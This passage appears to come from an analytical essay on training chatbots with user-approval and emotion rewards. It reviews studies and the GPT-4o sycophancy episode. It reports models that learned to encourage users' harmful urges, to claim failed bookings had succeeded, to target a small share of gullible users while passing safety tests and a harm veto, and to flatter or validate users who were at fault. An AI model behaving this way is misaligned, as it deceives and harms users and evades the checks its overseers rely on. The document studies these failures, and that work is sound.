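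Mood is probably the easiest of these to change, since a joke or a kind word just before the question may be enough. Psychologists disagree about how much a passing mood affects people's judgments of their lives as a whole, but a questionnaire for chatbot users may ask something narrower. The one amandango proposes asks how the chat made the person feel, which comes close to asking for *M* directly.

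Flattery raises *M* too. It can also raise *B*, by persuading someone that a weak business plan is brilliant or that a quarrel wasn't their fault. (On a theory that equates wellbeing with life satisfaction, some of this rise would count as a real gain, at least until the plan failed.)

Hints raise ratings through what survey researchers call demand effects, in which people guess which answer the questioner hopes for and shift their own toward it. Training tends to add the cues that a careful survey designer would remove. If saying "I'm so glad this has been helping you" just before the rating screen produces better ratings, training makes replies like it more common.

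A change in *S* is one form of what health researchers call response shift. Patients whose condition worsens sometimes keep reporting the same quality of life because they have come to judge it differently. A chatbot could produce the same shift by telling a lonely user that most adults have no close friends. Lower standards aren't always bad, and a therapist may lower a perfectionist's standards on purpose. The rating rises in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the change is healthy acceptance or resignation.

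A chatbot can also raise the average rating by changing who answers. Suppose that 80 of its 100 users would rate their lives at 7 and the other 20 at 3, for an average of 6.2. If the chatbot is curt with the unhappy users and 15 of them leave before the question appears, the average among the remaining 85 is about 6.8. Survey researchers call this difference non-response bias. It equals the share of people who don't answer multiplied by the gap between the average of those who do and the average of those who don't (here 0.15 × 3.76, or about 0.56). A developer could count each missing answer as a bad result, but that would reward the chatbot for getting people to answer.

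### Harmful replies that simulated users approved of

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model trains on approval from users who sometimes approve of the wrong things. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. They then trained it in rounds:

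1. The latest version of the model talked to simulated users, starting from situations that another language model had written. There were about 128,000 of these in all.
2. A language model took the user's point of view and rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and the model trained on both.

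The conversations came from four environments, each with its own opening for a bad strategy:

- In *therapy-talk*, users describe an urge to do something harmful, such as drinking, gambling or stealing, and approve of replies that support it.
- In *booking-assistance*, users ask for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets. The booking tool always returns an error that the user can't see, and users tend to react badly if the chatbot mentions it.
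- In *action-advice*, users are unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who go ahead have a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation higher.
- In *political-questions*, users ask about a contested topic in a way that reveals their opinion, and like to hear agreement.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four chatbots. The therapy chatbot encouraged users' urges and sometimes gave practical tips. For example, it told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that selling medicine taken from work was a reasonable way to raise money. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had gone through, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if it had never attempted the booking. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of whatever the user was considering. The political chatbot, which was fairly sycophantic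 from the start, came to agree even with extreme views.

The booking result shows another way to raise what users report, one that is rarely a problem in ordinary surveys. A chatbot that handles someone's bookings controls what that person knows about their own affairs in a way that a pollster doesn't. The chatbot raised *B* in the formula by lying, and a satisfied rating from that user would have been sincere.

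#### Two percent of users

In the first version of therapy-talk, every simulated user rewarded harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic, because many people who talk to a therapist would rather hear a difficult truth. They therefore split the simulated users into two groups. "Gameable" users approved of harmful encouragement, and the chatbot saw background notes suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on it. The other users approved of good advice, and their notes suggested that they were independent.

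Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A policy can reply differently to different prompts, so it doesn't have to give up one group's approval to gain the other's. When the gameable group is smaller, its members appear less often in training, but harmful encouragement still scores best with those who do appear. The change in the model's behavior would hardly affect an average taken over all users.

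One might suspect that the word "gullible" gave the game away. Williams and colleagues checked this in follow-up runs where half the users were gameable:

- When the only cue in the notes was a favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, the model learned the harmful behavior faster than before. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling someone gullible may have made the model more careful with them.
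- When there were no notes and the users' messages were hard to tell apart, the model struggled after one turn but managed after two.
- When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to work out who was who as the chat went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others.

The last of these shows harm spreading to people who never rewarded it, because the model often misclassified them.

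#### Mitigations

Williams and colleagues tried two main mitigations. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which made the problem harder to notice.

The second approach was to have GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. The versions tested were a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of written principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff, and one that used the vetoed conversations as negative examples. Vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly best. In therapy-talk, GPT-4o-mini caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In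 booking-assistance, vetoes stopped the outright lies, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. GPT-4o-mini missed much of this even though its instructions said that hiding errors from the user was deceptive.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect much either. Scores often barely changed after training, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model.

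For a developer training on a wellbeing measure, talk of the user's wellbeing in a model's reasoning is weak evidence that its advice is good. Williams and colleagues had a therapy-talk model write out its motives before replying, and it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. In one case it wrote that a small dose of methamphetamine would help a man three days into abstinence keep his job. It isn't clear that such text reflects how a model arrives at its reply.

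#### How far the result goes

This was an early experiment with small models, although the same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It is good evidence that models trained this way learn harmful strategies when users reward them. It doesn't show how many real people would reward them, because Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users do so. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. The conversations were also short, and training on chats of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer ones make manipulation worse.

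They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, because it requires only that a few users approve of bad advice. This is fairly convincing evidence that the risk exists, but less convincing evidence that a commercial system would behave this way, since companies train on several rewards at once and hear from real users, who may complain when a booking turns out not to exist.

### Hearts and thumbs from real users

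*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from real users. It tests the same basic idea as Williams and colleagues' work, that training on users' approval teaches a model to obtain approval by unintended means. It isn't a replication, because its experiment used a larger model, ordinary conversations and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

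Users of Meta's AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They checked it on ten earlier chatbot versions and found a correlation of 0.95 between its scores and the change in hearts each version had received in live tests. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts carried, and randomly assigned each user to one. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

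| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The trained models' replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one, and the models learned to say goodbye. They asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

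In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a user says that their day is going badly. The baseline reply expresses sympathy and ends with a question about what is on the user's mind. The reply with the higher predicted score expresses similar sympathy, adds that tough times are temporary, lists some resources and leaves out the question. The user may well like the second reply more, but it gives them less of an opening to explain what is wrong.

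The correlation of 0.95 didn't prevent any of this, for two reasons. First, it came from ten models that had not trained on predicted hearts, so it described conditions before optimization. Second, the prediction largely held, since the new models did receive more hearts from real people, but the link between a heart and a good reply weakened. Han and colleagues had supported that link by showing that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, which is evidence about retention rather than wellbeing.

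Predictions of what users will approve of can also be wrong. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive models for a character-based chat product, trained to increase engagement. A reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's for 70.7% of prompts from real users, well above the usual 50–65%. But in the live test, the share of users who engaged hardly changed, and engagement among those who did fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that training had pushed the model into a region where the reward model was unreliable. Training on predicted approval can therefore fail either because users do not approve as predicted or because what they approve of does not benefit them.

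*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) responds to Han and colleagues by predicting several user behaviors over several time spans instead of one reaction. This would help a developer see that goodbyes bring more heart reactions at first but lead to fewer questions later. It would help less with flattery, because a flattered user may show every sign of satisfaction for months.

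#### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case in a deployed product. OpenAI reports that the new model praised people, validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at that time.

OpenAI's explanation concerns the balance between rewards. It had tested several changes separately, including the reward from thumbs data, and each looked beneficial. Together, it believes, they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while thumbs data gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 10% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.59 to 0.54. If they count for 30%, the flattering reply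 wins by 0.62 to 0.57. The switch comes at 20%, and neither reward has changed. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI didn't publish its weights.)

In its first account of the episode, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That matches what one would expect from a reward that mostly reflects *M*. But OpenAI also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of past chats made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

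OpenAI's tests before launch included no measure that could have contradicted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company was researching emotional reliance and how models mirror users' feelings, but this work wasn't yet part of its launch process, and it had no specific launch test for sycophancy. It has since said it will add one and will block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests with users look good.

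### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Neither Han and colleagues nor OpenAI measured what flattering replies did to the people who liked them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, come closer to doing so. They first measured how common such replies are by giving 11 leading models 11,587 prompts about personal and social situations. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than human advisers did. The prompts also included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the author was in the wrong, and the models sided with the author in 51% of these posts.

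Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. Afterward, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

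| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each figure is the average rating after sycophantic replies minus the average after critical ones. Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label significantly reduced the effect. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 50% apologized or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after critical ones.

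The same participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher, reported more trust in the adviser and were 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. A developer who trained a chatbot on any of these ratings would push it toward the replies that made people less willing to apologize. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants also described the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as objective at the same rate. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies seldom told people outright that they were right. For example, when a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model called this unconventional but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

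The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the figures measure the gap between endorsement and criticism. Some of that gap may come from criticism making people more contrite than they would have been without any advice. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have had little to apologize for and been correct to feel more in the right. The imagined dilemmas avoid this problem, since the forum's readers had already judged them, but there the participants had no relationship at stake. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after one interaction, so harm to anyone's wellbeing is a plausible inference from their results, but they did not observe it.

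People can rate a chatbot's advice highly without being influenced by it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic, but donations didn't differ between the groups. Similarly, *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. The danger is therefore that users' ratings are a poor guide to the advice's effects, good or bad, rather than that people do whatever a pleasant chatbot suggests.

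### Advice that people followed

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people, a representative sample of the UK, each talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly assigned control group chatted about hobbies and interests. Everyone completed established questionnaires on mood, mental health and life satisfaction before the chat, right after it, and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into one wellbeing score.

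At the follow-up, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice. About 60% of the control group, who had discussed hobbies, also reported following GPT-4o's advice. People acted on serious advice almost as readily as on trivial advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following it.

People who discussed a problem with the model had no higher wellbeing afterward than the control group. Right after the chat, they scored slightly lower (a coefficient of −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to −0.03). By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared (−0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). Giving the model personal details about the user led to slightly higher wellbeing at follow-up than leaving them out, but still no higher than in the control group.

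A company that surveyed only its own advice-seekers would have seen much more encouraging results. When the follow-up asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", people who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, and their wellbeing had improved more. The control group showed both differences too, at about the same size for the rating and if anything larger for wellbeing, so they don't show that the advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were ready to change their lives may both follow advice and feel better. They also raise the possibility of a demand effect, in which people who report following advice also report improvement because they think the study expects it.

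The trial can't show that advice from AI is useless, because its control group also talked to an AI, and both kinds of conversation might have helped equally or not at all. It covered a single session, and GPT-4o had not been trained on a wellbeing measure. The trial also didn't find harm on average. In each condition, 6–8% of participants got noticeably worse on short screening questions for depression or anxiety, with a similar rate in the control group.

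### Making self-reports harder to raise artificially

A defender of self-reports could point out that Luettgau and colleagues' disappointing result came from asking people how they were doing. No other measure shows so directly whether someone is lonely or content with their life. Rubrics and simulated users leave out the person's own judgment. A developer that overrides what people say about their own lives because it thinks it knows better raises the worry about paternalism again.

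This reply seems right about measurement, since the participants in that trial had little reason to please GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had not been trained to raise their scores on these questionnaires. It is a weaker argument for using the answers as a reward, because training would then systematically push the chatbot towards replies that raise the scores. How much weaker depends on how the developer collects the answers, since different designs address different ways a chatbot can raise reported wellbeing without improving it.

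Surveying users some time after a chat keeps its brief effects on mood out of their answers. The effect of a joke at the end of a chat has worn off after two weeks, and in Luettgau and colleagues' trial even the initial dip was gone by then. A delay is less effective against false beliefs, as the cases of Claude users who were misled but satisfied show. It also fails if people keep using the chatbot in the meantime, since the chatbot can cheer them up again on the day of the survey.

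If an independent surveyor words the questions and picks the date at random, the chatbot can't choose a convenient moment for the survey or make a leading remark just before it. It could still have spent the previous two weeks telling the user how much progress they were making. To deal with non-response, the surveyor should also sample from everyone who started a chat, including people who left after two messages, and pursue those who don't reply. Response rates can be far higher than for hearts, which users leave on one message in a thousand. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants until the follow-up, with no sign that any condition lost more than the others.

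A comparison group controls for improvement that would have happened anyway and for demand effects that are equally strong in both groups. It doesn't control for influences on users' answers that come only from the trained chatbot. Random assignment can therefore show that a model raised ratings, but not why. OpenAI compared its GPT-4o update with the existing model before launch, and Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to their models. Both comparisons correctly found that people liked the new model more.

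Response shift is the hardest to rule out. A user whose standards have fallen will sincerely report doing better, no matter when they are asked or who asks, and a comparison group will make the change look like a benefit. None of the experiments above measured users' standards, so response shift from chatbots is still a theoretical prediction. Health researchers sometimes check for it by asking patients at follow-up to rate again how they were at the start, then comparing that with the original answer. If a user rated their social life a 4 in January but in March says that January deserved a 6, their standard has probably fallen, although they may just remember January badly. Answers to concrete questions, such as how many evenings someone spent with friends last week, depend less on standards.

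Checking concrete facts also helps guard against flattery and deception. Whether a hotel has the reservation, or whether the user apologized to their sister, doesn't depend on how the user feels about the chatbot. Such facts cover only a small part of a person's life, but they help show whether glowing reports come from people whose circumstances have changed.

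## Training on the emotions of simulated users

Surveying people about their lives takes weeks, but training needs a score for every conversation. A language model that plays the user can supply one immediately by rating how the user supposedly feels. Several research teams have trained chatbots directly on these ratings, and their papers are the clearest published cases of optimizing an emotional measure. The experiments can show what a chatbot learns to do when it is rewarded for a simulated user's mood, though not whether wellbeing improves or declines.

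### How RLVER turns mood into a reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, describe a method developed at the Chinese technology company Tencent. A simulator called SAGE gives a language model a persona, a backstory and a hidden intention that it must not reveal. Of the 500 simulated users in training, 58 want advice that could really help them and 66 want to be guided toward self-reflection. Another 66 want to hear that they weren't at fault, and 57 want praise for what they did. The rest mostly want empathy, a listener or an analysis of what happened. Each conversation runs as follows:

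1. The simulated user describes a problem, and the chatbot replies.
2. The simulator reasons in writing about what the reply was trying to convey, whether it fits the hidden intention, and how this character would feel about it. It then moves an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, up or down by at most 10 points.
3. The simulator writes the user's next message in a tone that fits the new score.
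4. This repeats until the score reaches 100, the user gives up, or the conversation hits a turn limit.
5. The final score, divided by 100, becomes the reward for the whole conversation. A user who ends at 65 earns the chatbot 0.65.

Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable" because a researcher can read the reasoning the simulator uses to derive each change. The word has a stronger meaning in mathematics, where a program checks the model's answer against the correct one. A simulated user's feelings are whatever the simulator computes, so there is no correct answer to check them against. The simulator's instructions also define emotion as a mix of mood and engagement in the conversation, so even a perfectly accurate score would measure how someone feels during a chat and how interested they are in continuing it, not their wellbeing.

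The chatbot is also instructed to act as a friend whose goal is to improve the user's mood or "to make your relationship with them closer". A closer relationship with a chatbot may be harmless, but the reward would not fall if a user began to neglect other people for it.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with two reinforcement-learning algorithms called PPO and GRPO. With each algorithm, they trained one version that wrote out its reasoning before every reply and one that didn't. They tested the results on the Sentient Benchmark, which consists of new emotional-support conversations with SAGE users, and on casual chat:

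| Version | Sentient Benchmark | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO, no reasoning | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO, reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no reasoning | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO, reasoning | 72.0 | 53.0 |

The best version came close to the 82.4 scored by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training cut the share of its support conversations that ended with the user below 10 points from 76% to 9%. The model improved much less in casual chat, where 30% of conversations still ended below 10. Its scores in mathematics and coding hardly changed.

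Wang and colleagues had a language model label the support strategies in the models' replies. Praise and "deep empathy" became far more common during training, while advice stayed rare. In the best version, deep empathy rose more than eightfold. That category includes telling the user a personal story, and one example in the labeling instructions is a supporter who recalls crying under a quilt in the last year of high school. A chatbot, unlike a friend, can't say this truthfully. The paper doesn't report how much of the increase came from such stories, which would lower the emotion score only if the simulated user objected to them.

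The versions trained without a reasoning step tended to settle on generic replies such as "I'm here for you" or "You're not alone". One plausible reason is that a line like this suits nearly every character a little, whereas a more specific reply risks misjudging the hidden intention. The default simulator probably made this easier, since by Wang and colleagues' account it could respond well to general encouragement that missed what the user wanted. (Stock phrases in deployed products may have other causes.)

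Chatbots are repetitive when giving emotional support even without this kind of training. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compared human supporters with three older chatbots in multi-turn conversations. The chatbots reused a tactic, such as advice or validation, in their next reply 50–56% of the time, compared with 27% for the humans. Repetition had a modest negative correlation with willingness to re-engage (−0.29). A measure of how similar consecutive replies were in meaning did not detect this repetition.

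### Testing on the simulator used in training

By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the same model judged what counts as comforting, even though the 100 test scenarios were new. If DeepSeek-V3 overestimates how much people enjoy praise, training would teach the chatbot to praise more, and the extra praise would raise its empathy score on the test.

Wang and colleagues built a second, more demanding simulator, which simulates a user who reveals less about their feelings and responds well only when a reply addresses their hidden intention. The best model's score fell from 79.2 on the original simulator to 59.6 on this one. Some of that drop is expected from a harder test, and it is unclear how much of the original gain survived because there is no score for the untrained model. Surprisingly, a model trained on the demanding simulator did worse on both, scoring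 66.4 on the original and 44.7 on the demanding one. The first model's lead on the demanding simulator is evidence against the idea that it had merely exploited a lenient one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second model did worse because a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from.

Wang and colleagues' broader case for simulated emotion as a training signal is reasonable. A learned reward model is opaque, but anyone can read why a simulated user's mood fell. A wide range of personas and intentions makes it harder for one trick to please every simulated user. The score covers a whole conversation, so a reply that sounds kind but leads nowhere can score poorly. Earlier work found that the score correlates strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy. Wang and colleagues also checked for longer replies, a well-known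 form of reward hacking, and found that the best model's scores improved before its replies grew longer.

These points support using the simulator for measurement more than as a reward. The correlation with the questionnaire comes from work that used the score only for evaluation. Padding has been ruled out, but flattery and invented stories haven't been tested. The published results don't show overoptimization, but language models made every judgment of empathy, so the results include no measure that could have revealed it.

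Later methods have mostly refined how they reward individual replies. Suppose a clumsy reply lowers one user's score from 70 to 65, and a thoughtful one raises another's from 20 to 30. Rewarding the resulting score would favor the clumsy reply. *MICA* (2026) instead rewards the change in score, which favors the thoughtful one, using a method inspired by the potential-based shaping described earlier. *EIBench* (2026) likewise scores each turn by whether it makes the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. Both improve credit assignment but still rely on a simulator to measure improvement.

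### Echo-N1 and the failure of accurate judges

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) criticizes SAGE for using one model both to play the user and to score the conversation. The team, at the company NatureSelect, trained a 32-billion-parameter AI companion on rewards from two judges instead. One judge scores empathy, inferring what the user needs from the conversation, and the other scores how human a reply sounds. Simulated users helped produce some of the dialogues that the companion first learned to imitate, and the team used them again in testing, but their emotions never served as a reward. The project's most useful results concern the judges, because the team tried several and some failed badly.

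For empathy, they compared two kinds of reward model trained on the same preference data. A scalar model reads a reply and outputs one number. A generative model writes out its reasoning and then states which of two replies is better. The scalar model picked the better reply in 98% of test pairs and the generative one in 93.3%. (The generative model faced a stricter standard, since it had to be right with the two replies in either order.)

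Training on the scalar model went wrong within a few steps. The policy's replies grew until they hit the maximum length, and the reward rose with them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the preference data, in which the better replies were usually longer. With the generative judge, the reward rose steadily without the same growth in reply length.

The way the team computed the reward also affected how soon hacking began. When they used the scalar model's raw score, it began after about 3,000 samples. When they rewarded the estimated probability that a reply was better than a fixed, fairly good reference answer, it began after about 4,000. Converting that probability to a yes or no also delayed hacking. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no reward stops growing once the reply beats the reference. If padding raises the estimated chance of beating the reference from 0.6 to 0.9, a continuous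 reward goes up by half, while a yes-or-no reward stays at 1. Padding still raises the reward whenever it turns a loss into a win, which may be why these changes delayed hacking but didn't prevent it.

From the start, the generative judge used a yes-or-no comparison with a reference, and the team paired it with the reward for sounding human. These choices may have contributed to its stability, along with its written reasoning.

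To judge human-likeness, the team first asked leading commercial models to tell human replies from machine-written ones. The models did slightly better than chance at best, and a policy trained on their verdicts produced strange text that fooled them. The team then trained two judges, one that saw only the reply and one that also saw the conversation before it. The reply-only judge was slightly more accurate on ordinary test data and far more accurate on a collection of the earlier hacks. In training, however, it rewarded natural-sounding replies that made no sense in context, and the team found only the judge with context usable.

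| Judge | Ordinary test data | Harder test data | When used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, scalar | 98.0% | 78.3% | Replies grew to the maximum length |
| Empathy, generative | 93.3% | 69.0% | Stable |
| Human-likeness, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% | Natural-sounding incoherence |
| Human-likeness, with context | 89.5% | 31.3% | Usable |

For empathy, the harder data were replies from a model that hadn't supplied the training examples. In both pairs, the judge that was more accurate on both kinds of data failed in training, so choosing a reward by test accuracy would have meant picking the wrong judge both times.

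This happens because a fixed test set measures how often a judge is right about replies that already exist. If the better reply were also the longer one in 90% of test pairs, a judge that only counted words would score 90%. Training against that judge would produce replies that were long but not otherwise good, and the test set would contain few or no replies like those. Han and colleagues' predictor of hearts had the same weakness. Even a test set of known hacks offers limited protection, because it covers the tricks that an earlier policy found against an earlier judge. Training a policy against the judge for a while and reading what it writes is more informative.

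Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of 30 difficult simulated conversations, compared with none for the model it started from. The test improves on SAGE because the model playing the user isn't shown the scoring criteria and a separate judge does the scoring. But that judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also helped write the preference data and supplied the reference answers for training, so some of the gain may reflect Echo-N1 learning the style of empathy that Gemini scores highly.

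### Users who want to hear that they did nothing wrong

The best check on this kind of training so far uses a different simulator and real people's dilemmas. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) started from the same small Qwen model as RLVER and used its 500 user profiles, but had a newer model, Qwen3.6, play the users. They varied only the share of users who privately want validation, setting it at 0%, 12%, 24.6% (RLVER's own mix) or 50%. They then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in half of these posts. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they weren't in the wrong and didn't mention any fault of theirs.

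Models trained without validation-seekers endorsed at-fault posters about as often as the original model (34% of the time). Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised the rate by 3 to 4 points.

A rise like this could mean that the model had become worse at telling who was at fault, or that it had simply become readier to take the poster's side. Zhang, Xie and colleagues separated the two with signal-detection theory. Let *H* be the share of blameless posters whom the model endorses and *F* the share of at-fault posters. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) ≈ 1. Then

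- discrimination: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The original model had *H* = 0.61 and *F* = 0.34, which gives *d*′ ≈ 0.69 and *c* ≈ 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered the criterion by 0.46 and, if anything, raised discrimination slightly, by 0.12. Applied to the original model, these changes would raise its endorsement rate to about 79% for blameless posters and 49% for at-fault ones. The trained model could still tell the two groups apart, but it sided with both more readily, which helps people who wrongly blame themselves and harms those who need to apologize.

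Asking for honesty made little difference. When at-fault posters added a request to be told directly if they were in the wrong, their endorsement rate still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 for posters who asked for nothing. (These figures average the models trained with 24.6% and 50% validation-seekers.)

This differs from Williams and colleagues' result, in which a model that could identify susceptible users learned to mislead mostly them. RLVER hides the user's intention from the model, and the user's first message only weakly hints at it. A model that can't tell who wants validation does best on average by validating everyone more. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues stated the user's goal during training, the model behaved more like Williams and colleagues' models. It endorsed users who said they wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. When posters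 with other goals were at fault, it endorsed them less often than the original model did.

The emotion score was not the only cause of the effect. Zhang, Xie and colleagues replaced it with a general rating of the dialogue by a model that saw neither the score nor the user's profile, and about three quarters of the effect remained. That model could still tell from the dialogue how pleased the user sounded. Existing tests of sycophancy and emotional intelligence mostly did not detect the change.

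The result is fairly robust within its setting. It held under judges from different model families, and two human annotators largely agreed with the two main judges. But it depends on simulated users who reward validation more than candor, and it is unclear how many real users do. Published models trained for empathy show a weaker and less consistent pattern. Five of the six that Zhang, Xie and colleagues could test were more likely than their base models to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. For the RLVER model trained with GRPO, the increase was only 3 to 6 points. These models also differ from their base models in more ways than the mix of users, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

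Agreeing with a simulated user doesn't always please them either. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) includes a conversation in which an RLVER model endorsed a user's hostile view of a conflict, and the user's emotion score fell to 10. The score ended at 45 with the untrained model and at 98 with the paper's own method. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate a method that competes with RLVER, but it suggests that the RLVER model had learned to agree habitually, even when agreement lowered the user's score.

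### Sentiment rewards and real people

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares a mood reward with a task reward. Its assistant finds and books things for simulated users, such as restaurant tables, so it is clear whether a conversation succeeded. After each reply, the simulator labels the user's emotion as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). The mood reward is how much better that label is than the labels alternative replies would have received.

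| Training | Tasks completed | Average sentiment | Errors in stating facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human dialogues, no emotion labels | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
| Imitation, with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| …then sentiment reward only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| …then task reward only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| …then both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Training on sentiment alone produced the happiest simulated users and the fewest completed tasks. Feng and colleagues think the assistant may have drawn positive reactions even when its replies contained invented or incomplete information. That resembles the false confirmations in Williams and colleagues' booking environment, although Feng and colleagues didn't design their users to be gullible. The two goals don't always conflict. With a different underlying model, the sentiment reward raised task completion from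 47.5% to 49.8%.

Feng and colleagues also had paid participants do assigned tasks with the assistant. On a five-point scale, people rated how they felt afterward at 4.22 for the version trained on both rewards and 4.05 for the version with no emotion training. About 91% of ratings for the first version and 88% for the second said the person had received all the information they needed. With roughly 100 ratings per version, these differences are too small to be conclusive. The participants also wrote much shorter and blunter requests than the simulator did, so even in this simple setting the simulated users were a poor model of how people behave. The team didn't test the version trained on sentiment alone with participants, so it is unknown whether real people would have responded to it as positively as the simulated users did.

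## Coldness when less use or less reliance is rewarded

Rewards for approval or good mood push a chatbot toward pleasing people. To avoid this, a developer might instead reward the chatbot when users spend less time with it or show fewer signs of emotional reliance. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely, which gives the idea some support. But people also leave a chatbot that is unpleasant, evasive or useless, and a reward for lower use is the same whether users need the chatbot less or have been driven away by it.

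### Two ways for use to fall

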